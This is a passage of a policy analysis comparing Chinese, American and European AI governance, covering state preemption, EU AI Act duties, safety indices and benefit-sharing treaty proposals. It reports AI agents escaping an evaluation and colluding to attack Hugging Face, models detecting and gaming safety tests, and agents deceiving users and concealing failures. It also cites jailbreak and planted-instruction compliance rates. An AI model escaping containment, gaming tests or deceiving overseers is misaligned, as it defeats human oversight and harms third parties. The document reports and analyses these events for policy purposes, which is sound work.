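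Trump called the accord "morally binding". No agency can fine a company for breaking it, but it may have an indirect legal effect. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then ask why a company that caused harm had no outside auditor when its rivals did.

Federal agencies can also use older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices after the agent incidents of 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. These powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong and do not set a safety standard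 in advance.

### The dispute over state law

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want one national standard to replace the many state AI laws. This would involve *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress has so far refused to adopt this approach. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

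The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A December 2025 order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy and civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law.

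The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant can stop a state AI law that the federal government may have no power to annul, and this pressure began to work before any court had settled the question. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

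Congress has moved from debating whether to override state laws to debating which ones to override. In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* on a House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor instead, so that stricter state laws would survive. For example, a state could require an audit every year even if the federal act required one every two years.

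At the beginning of December 2026, no federal statute overrode the state AI laws as a group. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not endorsed Trahan's changes and that Democrats had won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January. A bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

Companies object that a floor would leave them with differing state rules. At a debate on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group argued that these differences burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Utah's sponsor replied that states can try out different approaches and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The small-business argument is stronger for laws on products that thousands of small firms sell than for the frontier laws,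 which exempt small developers from most or all of their duties.

### Europe's risk tiers and the 2026 delay

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the four risk tiers of the EU's AI Act:

- **Prohibited practices** include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted collection of facial images.
- **High-risk systems** include software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and safety components of products such as medical devices. They carry the strictest duties on design, monitoring and compliance.
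- **Limited-risk systems** must be open about being AI. A chatbot has to tell users what it is, and synthetic images, sound and text need a mark that software can read.
- **Minimal-risk systems**, which make up most AI, have few or no duties under the Act.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. For uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI inside regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

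Fines rise with the seriousness of the breach. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum for breaching the transparency rules or the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of turnover. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies in each case.

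### Duties on general-purpose models

The four tiers classify AI by use, which suits a hiring tool better than a model that can do thousands of different tasks. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, in force since 2 August 2025. Every provider must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source providers can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

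Further duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, designate other models. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers must evaluate the model and test it adversarially, by deliberately trying to make it fail or misusing it. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Publishing the weights does not exempt a provider from these duties.

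The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and the safety and security of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

The safety chapter asks for a company framework much like the one California requires, with thresholds and safeguards that the company sets for itself. The European company, however, gives its framework to a regulator that can question it, the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a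 model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### European enforcement so far

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending two sets of questions in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent one set, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Such requests come before formal proceedings and do not establish a breach.

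The agent incidents have already raised questions about what the Act covers. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's July incident from a company blog post. The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and the models in such incidents may still be in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, European regulators would have little authority over a dangerous model until its developer put it on the market.

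The office has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. Enforcement within the member states is further behind. By March 2026, only eight had given the Commission the single contact point that all of them were required to name by August 2025. National authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, so these delays could postpone protection for job applicants and borrowers even after the rules' new start dates.

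### One model under both systems

Suppose that a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and plans to release it in the United States and Europe in March 2027. It has signed the European code but not the White House accord. The main instruments affect it as follows:

| Instrument | Who is covered | In effect from | Binding on the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
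| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers may join | June 2026 | No |
| White House accord | Six signatories | September 2026 | No |
| California's frontier act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Yes |

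**Before release**, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations, probably while training is still under way. It then evaluates the model, runs adversarial tests, reduces the risks and secures the weights. Under the code, it gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the model. In California, it publishes its framework and, no later than the release, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and any role outside evaluators played. New York also requires it to publish a safety framework. The company can voluntarily offer the model to the NSA for testing. Neither the European nor the American rules require it to wait for official approval.

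**After release**, the company must make clear to European users that its chatbot is AI and put a machine-readable mark on the chatbot's output. It must also keep monitoring for new risks and answer the AI Office's questions. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send California a summary of any catastrophic risks from using its models internally. This last duty applies even to unreleased models, which China's filing procedure generally does not cover, but it only requires reporting and gives the state no power to stop the models' use.

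**After a serious incident**, the company's reporting deadline depends on the jurisdiction and, in some cases, the kind of harm. If the model disrupts a hospital's systems and a patient dies, the European code allows two days for a first report on serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a first report on a death. New York allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, the AI Office could then evaluate the model, order changes or have it withdrawn from the market.

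Suppose instead that the model escapes from a test before release and breaks into a French company's servers, but nobody is hurt. California's definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or bodily injury, so the AI company might not have to report the incident to the state unless the model also deceived its developers in a way that made a catastrophe markedly more likely. In Europe, the code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though the Act may not apply to a model still in testing. The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing is meant to cover this kind of event, but no general federal AI law would require the AI company to tell the US government about it.

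The European Union could fine the company up to 3% of turnover, or $60 million, for breaching its duties on the model. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Losing access to the European market would probably matter more to a company of this size than either fine.

### Where the labels mislead

The federal government is reluctant to license models, as the term "market-led" suggests, but it has intervened when it saw a threat to national security. In June 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, although its order that month ruled out using the new testing scheme to create a licensing requirement. A company therefore cannot assume it is free to release a model just because no statute requires a permit. The Congressional Research Service suggests that legislators consider how such interventions affect companies' willingness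 to comply with the voluntary scheme.

The government also promotes the industry directly. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) sets up a national effort to sell American AI abroad and to have American "standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump personally pressed Nvidia's directors in November 2026 to reinstate their chief executive, and the directors did so. Some of these interventions serve security and others serve commerce, and companies may find them harder to predict than a published rule.

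The label "rights-based" fits the EU's risk tiers better than its policy as a whole. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The omnibus gave businesses more time to comply, which delayed protections for people whom high-risk systems may harm. In December 2026 the Commission can fine the developer of an advanced model for poor security, but a job applicant rejected by hiring software must wait another year for the Act's main safeguards.

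## Which model works better: comparative studies, tests and surveys

Researchers have compared the three models' rules more often than their results. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compares the rules of the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China on five points: how well they reduce risk, how much they cover, how easily they adapt, how accountable they make AI, and how far they involve companies, academics and the public. It finds that Europe's approach has a clear structure, while the American approach leaves room for innovation but may lead to patchy enforcement. China can act quickly on a large scale, it finds, but limits public transparency and outside oversight. These findings mostly describe the rules, which may work differently in practice if, for example, a broad law is badly enforced or companies lobby to bend a flexible one in their favour.

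### Four criteria and their weights

Four outcomes would be better measures of how well a model works: whether it keeps dangerous capabilities under control, whether civilian benefits reach most people, whether it protects people's rights, and whether the public accepts it. A state can do well on one and badly on another, so any overall ranking depends on how much weight each outcome gets.

Suppose State X scores 6 out of 10 for controlling dangers, 8 for spreading benefits, 3 for rights and 7 for public acceptance, while State Y scores 6, 5, 8 and 6. With equal weights, Y wins by 6.25 to 6. If benefits count for half the total and the other three criteria for a sixth each, X wins by 6.7 to 5.8, even though neither state has changed anything. A government whose citizens lack doctors might reasonably give benefits the extra weight, while a journalist who fears arrest would probably choose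 equal weights.

A good average score can also hide a disastrous failure. Excellent medical software does not make up for an AI system that helps someone start a pandemic, so it may be better to treat control of dangerous capabilities as a minimum that every governance model must meet. The problem with scoring public acceptance is that a government that controls the news can raise its own score.

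### Whether the labels fit

A comparison also needs three distinct models. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, replaces the usual labels with a two-axis map. The vertical axis shows the state's direct control over AI, which counts only where the state is both willing and able to use it. The horizontal axis shows private power, from many weaker companies on the left to a few dominant ones on the right.

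CERRE places China in the upper left, with strong state control and dispersed private power. The AI Act alone would put the EU in the upper right, where a strong regulator faces strong companies, but European competition law pulls it towards the left. The United States has moved the most. The Biden administration sought more federal control over a concentrated industry. In the first half of 2025, the Trump administration dropped much of that control and relied more on competition. CERRE argues that since the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Washington has treated the whole industry as a national asset and moved towards China's corner.

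The positions come from the author's judgement rather than measurement. China has some very large AI companies, but CERRE counts their power as dispersed because they are subordinate to the state, so the horizontal axis partly measures state control a second time. The American move is also open to dispute, because Washington has suspended access to a model but still has no general power to license AI. Amazon and Microsoft supported CERRE's project, although its call for tougher competition enforcement would not obviously help either of them.

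Wenlong Li's criticism goes further and casts doubt on giving a whole country a single position. According to Sun's summary for the University of Turku, Li points out that regulation and industry keep changing each other, in addition to the disagreements and enforcement gaps mentioned earlier. Li also describes a "New California Effect", in which one American state gains wide influence over AI and data rules, which a single position for the United States hides. He offers no scale of his own for ranking the three powers, and the practical lesson is to compare particular rules and how officials enforce them. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, take a similar approach to China by looking separately at the state's roles as an investor in AI, a buyer and a regulator.

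The choice of what to compare can favour one country or bloc. A review of Bradford's book for IGCC, a University of California research institute, notes that her scheme gives more weight to regulatory power than to the power of companies and infrastructure. This makes Europe look stronger, because its main strength is its rules.

### Safety practices of developers

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts, including researchers from the United States, Britain, Canada and China, graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence available up to 3 June 2026 and chose for themselves how to weight the indicators within each area. The final scores are averages of their grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

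| Developer | Based in | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- |
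| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. But Anthropic and xAI, which operate under the same federal government, are 2.01 points apart, nearly twice the difference between the two national averages. This suggests that a company's own choices matter at least as much as its country. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has the most extensive AI law. The European Commission could not yet fine model developers when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so Mistral's score is weak evidence of whether the AI Act will work.

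The Chinese results fit what Chinese law requires. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, such as unsafe answers and poor privacy, but all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. It criticises their reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks.

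The institute campaigns against those risks, which affects what it measures. Companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. The five companies that answered the survey had the five highest scores. They may be more careful, or they may have had better evidence to offer. Mistral told AFP that the framework does not suit its open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

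A count of published tests supports the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis, a Californian firm that sells research on the AI industry, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found specific safety results for 31 models (3.6%), only nine of which had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

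SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its smaller versions when calculating the percentage, so a company that tested one model and released ten sizes of it would appear to have disclosed little. It also ignored general claims about safe training. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis warned against using these percentages to rank companies, because companies name and count versions differently, and against assuming that an unpublished test never happened. SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies. Several of them publish safety reports for major models, but this count does not show how much larger their share would be.

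In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow harmful instructions planted by an attacker.

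These differences are large, but the Commerce Department also promotes exports of American AI, and its secretary presented the results as proof of American superiority. The center ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, without the filters that a public service in China must use. This fairly tested what a criminal could do with the weights, but it was a poor test of what a Chinese user would see. Both countries have since released much more capable models.

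*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that China is building to test large models for data leaks, invented answers and other problems. If governments test only what worries them most, their results will be hard to compare.

All such tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a Chinese filing, an American pre-release test and a European evaluation.

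### What each model would have caught in 2026

The most serious test of the three models so far was an accident. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

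China's filing procedure would probably not have stopped a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory. *AI Governance in China* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts China's assessments before release with the American and European emphasis on managing risks after deployment, but China's filing tests do not cover internal evaluations like this one.

American rules did not stop it either. The federal testing scheme is voluntary, and California's summaries of risks from internal use might have described the danger but would not have given anyone the power to end the evaluation. In Europe, the AI Office gained its main enforcement powers three weeks after the attack, and lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers models in testing. An inspector with access to the test environment and authority to stop the evaluation might have helped under any of the three governance models, but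 none of them routinely provides for one.

The US government did act quickly in June. The Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions were later placed on OpenAI's Sol. NDTV, which names the banned model as Anthropic's Mythos instead, reports that the government lifted the ban on 30 June, about two and a half weeks after imposing it. Such an order can keep a known capability away from foreign users, but it doesn't address accidents that officials learn about only afterwards.

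Most of the publicly known incidents involve American companies, but this does not show that Chinese laboratories are safer. The American companies and their victims disclosed many of these incidents, and outside investigators had access to OpenAI's records. The Indian Express cites a Reuters report that Chinese agents in tests had also deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures. The latest version of China's advisory safety framework warns of the same behaviour. A low number of reported incidents may reflect few accidents, fewer powerful agents in use, or less disclosure, and the public record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

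### Civilian benefits and rights

Figures on AI use do not clearly show which model works better. A survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported a figure of 32.7% for people aged 16 to 74 in the EU in 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. The age groups and questions differ, and the United States is much richer than China. The figures also count people who have used a chatbot, but do not measure whether it improved their health, schooling or income.

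Rights are easier to test where a chatbot refuses to answer. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. Pan and Xu are academics at American universities, and their questions concern subjects that Beijing censors, so the study does not measure what American companies restrict. Some of the difference may also come from training on internet text that was already censored. Still, the pattern closely matches the content rules and is probably the clearest measured effect of any of the three governance models on what users receive.

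There is less evidence on people assessed by AI systems, such as defendants, borrowers and job applicants. Wang and colleagues compare legal principles and argue that China should learn from the EU to avoid unacceptable risks from AI in the courts. The EU's main duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply, so how they will affect the way people are treated is still unknown.

### Public opinion

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. More than 28,000 adults outside the United States took part, along with an American sample. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew reports that in the median country 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. (The median country is the one in the middle when all 25 are ranked by their answers.)

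This is the best evidence for the appeal of the European model, but it has three weaknesses. Nine of the 25 countries surveyed are EU members, and China is not included. Few respondents can have known the details of any AI law, so many probably answered according to their general view of each power. The interviews also took place before Europe delayed its high-risk rules and the agent incidents of 2026 occurred.

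Polling in China is difficult for foreign organisations, and people may not answer honestly. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, used a list experiment to measure how honestly people answer. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Each person says only how many they agree with. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, about 60% must agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list method put support between 50% and 70%.

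AI is less dangerous to discuss than the Party, so respondents may exaggerate less about it. Edelman, a communications firm, found in its 2025 Trust Barometer that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The difference is large enough that some of it is probably real. But people can trust the technology without trusting a government's control of it, and neither kind of trust shows whether the technology is safe.

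### The case for each model

Supporters of state-led governance can point to its reach. China can check every public chatbot before release, require labels on all major platforms and direct a whole economy towards using AI. Its officials could probably require laboratories to test whether their models help people make biological weapons sooner than Congress or the EU could. But they have not done so, and citizens have few ways to make them. The control that allows quick action also keeps journalists and independent researchers from exposing mistakes. CERRE adds that governments know less about AI than its developers do and could steer the technology into a dead end.

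The market-led model has produced most of the leading systems, and its best companies have done the most detailed public safety work. Rival companies can try different safeguards, and a failure at one need not spread to the others. But competition also weakens promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause when a model becomes too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai reports the criticism that the Trump administration's approach favours large technology companies, narrows people's legal remedies and neglects fears about jobs. A Chinese university may have reasons to stress these faults, but many American critics make similar criticisms.

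The strongest argument for Europe's approach is that it gives people enforceable rights, gives a public regulator access to AI models, and lets courts check both companies and officials. The main objection, made in Practice Source's *AI Regulation and Human Rights*, is that commitment to rights without technological strength leads to principled rules for systems that the regulator "does not build and cannot fully steer". The rules are also hard to apply. Al-Maamari cites a study of more than 100 AI systems in which 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk, and the other 40% could not be classified. A Chinese comparison of governance models, *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, objects that Europe's centralised system leaves member states little room to experiment.

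A rule can spread because the market behind it is large, so foreign imitation does not prove that Europe's model works better. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) notes that in Bradford's original account, companies and small countries followed European rules more because of the EU's economic power than out of admiration.

A mixed model would try to combine these strengths. CERRE proposes that the EU join countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore in an approach with moderate state control and a more competitive industry. Buyers would depend less on a few foreign suppliers, and more companies could try different paths. But more developers also means more laboratories to monitor for dangerous capabilities. CERRE says that dispersed private power is harder for a state to monitor, and that weak control over many companies allows unexpected outcomes.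 A mixed model might therefore need open competition for ordinary products and much tighter control of the few most capable systems, which would depend on whether engineers can distinguish between the two.

### What the comparison cannot establish

Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of a governance model. China, the United States and the EU differ in wealth, political freedom, computing power, language and the size of their technology companies. In the second part of the University of Turku study, Sun traces their rules to differences in values, industries and institutions. Those same differences could also affect safety and adoption directly.

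The United States may regulate AI lightly partly because its companies dominate the field. *China's AI Policies* cites research on green industry by Allan and Nahm, who found that governments tend to let companies lead when a technology is uncertain and a few global leaders dominate it. If AI follows this pattern, the success of US companies would be weak evidence for light regulation.

The comparison is also harder because companies and AI models cross national borders. Anthropic and OpenAI sell in Europe and have signed the European code, so their safety frameworks may reflect European pressure as well as American choices. Someone in Kenya who downloads a Chinese model gets a model shaped by its training in China, but without the monitoring that Chinese law requires of services offered to the public.

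Studying changes within one jurisdiction would be more informative. New York's duties on large developers begin in January 2027, so researchers could compare what the same companies publish before and after that date. Europe's high-risk rules start at different times for hiring software and for AI in medical devices, which allows a similar comparison. Such studies could show how a particular rule affects a particular group of companies, though they would not settle which model is best.

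## Proposed rules for sharing benefits and limiting dangers

States can bargain over dangerous capabilities without agreeing on how best to govern AI at home, but they have to decide what they will share, who will pay for it and what recipients must do in return. Researchers have proposed several sets of rules since 2023, most of which define the limits more precisely than the benefits.

### What states could share

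*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 GovAI paper by Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, describes three things that the leading AI countries could share with the rest: the resources for building AI systems, access to finished systems, and money earned from AI.

**Resources** include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pay for a common pool of computing power, much as states jointly fund the CERN physics laboratory. Governments, charities or companies could also subsidise computing for chosen developers. A donor can reduce or stop computing time it provides over the internet, but cannot easily recover chips it has shipped.

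With these resources, a country can build systems for its own languages, crops and diseases. But the computing power that trains a crop-disease model can also train a dangerous one, and having more developers at the frontier may increase the pressure to skip safety tests. A single resource may be of little use without the others. A data centre needs engineers, for instance, but reportedly only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

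**Access** means that people can use a finished system, through an app, through a connection to the owner's computers, or by downloading its weights. AI companies could charge less in poor countries, and governments could subsidise users or lend them money. So far the sums have been small. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

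In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of average annual income in countries where the average is $1,145 or less. Cheaper subscriptions would still not reach the third of the world's population without reliable internet. The main danger of sharing access is that a criminal or a hostile government could get a capability without having to develop it. Recipients may also come to depend on a supplier that can cut them off.

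**Proceeds** are the most flexible benefit, because recipients can spend money on whatever they need most. Companies could pay out the money themselves, governments could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, companies promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. If world output were $100 trillion and the threshold 1% of it, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $1 trillion. Companies may find such a promise easier to make while the profits are still hypothetical, but poor countries could wait decades for a payment. Money doesn't directly give recipients a dangerous capability, though they could spend it on chips. The more likely problems are that donors don't pay, or that officials in the recipient country keep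 the money from reaching the people who need it.

### Why states would share

The motives for sharing affect which of these forms a government prefers. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives, which are economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical interest. They do not list fairness separately, but it underlies much of their discussion of growth. They worry that AI's gains will go mainly to rich countries and owners of capital, while workers elsewhere lose jobs to automation. Self-determination is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs.

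A frontier government's geopolitical interests include drawing other states into safety rules and winning allies and markets. It can pursue all of these with the same offer, so recipients may find it hard to tell whether a condition serves common safety or the donor's foreign policy.

Cash or cheap access to AI suits a government that wants growth, while one that wants self-determination will prefer chips, training and open weights, because it can keep using them without the donor's permission. But a donor that wants to enforce safety rules needs to provide something it can withdraw, such as a service that runs on the donor's computers. The benefits that most increase a recipient's independence are therefore the least suitable for enforcing those rules.

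### Designs that tie benefits to limits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed plan for enforcement. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. Each state's regulator would oversee its developers, and the organisation would check that the regulator met international minimum standards. A state would fail certification if its rules were too lax or it did not enforce them, according to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and stop selling those states specialised chips.

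Sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring states to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

The plan follows the model of civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves penalties to national authorities. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. For AI, the main benefit of certification would be trade. The plan also calls for the new organisation or a separate one to share safe AI technology, and for help with monitoring in states that have few inspectors.

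*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, puts more emphasis on benefits. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share benefits, and keep advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing from states outside the agreement. Sharing would compensate members for the costs of the other two commitments. Recipients could choose from subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. International experts and other members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

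O'Keefe writes for an American audience and presents sharing partly as an alternative to China's development programmes. His plan relies on the United States and its allies controlling the supply of advanced chips. He accepts that the plan would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and did not join.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go much further, proposing a single international facility that would be the only body in the world allowed to train models with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations. It would begin with narrow scientific systems and share discoveries, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on to another member. If it later built general-purpose systems that proved safe, members would also share the economic gains. The threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's frontier law, so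 every model that law covers would be illegal to train outside the facility. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside whether governments would accept such a ban.

The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses the same threshold. Member states would prohibit developing, possessing or using models above that threshold, whether civilian or military, and regulate less powerful models above 10²¹ operations. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The article on benefits is a single sentence that obliges each state to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute AI's benefits globally. It names no sum, deadline or responsible body, so a poor country that signed would accept specific restrictions without gaining a definite claim to any benefits.

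*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would allow development above a computing threshold if the developer passed audits of its models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause work that posed unacceptable risks. The proposal does not cover global inequality.

Researchers associated with Oxford start from the benefits instead. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. They also set out what countries outside the rich world need before they can make use of shared AI. Their framework is a toolkit for negotiators, whereas each of the other five designs describes one agreement or institution:

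| Design | Members | Limit | Benefit | Condition | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certified states | Minimum standards for civilian frontier AI | Trade; shared safe technology | Pass audits of national regulation | Loss of certificate and trade |
| Chips for Peace | US and allies, then most willing states | Safety rules; no spread of high-risk models | Choice of access, computing, training or cash | Regulate developers; restrict exports to outsiders | Expulsion; loss of chips and software |
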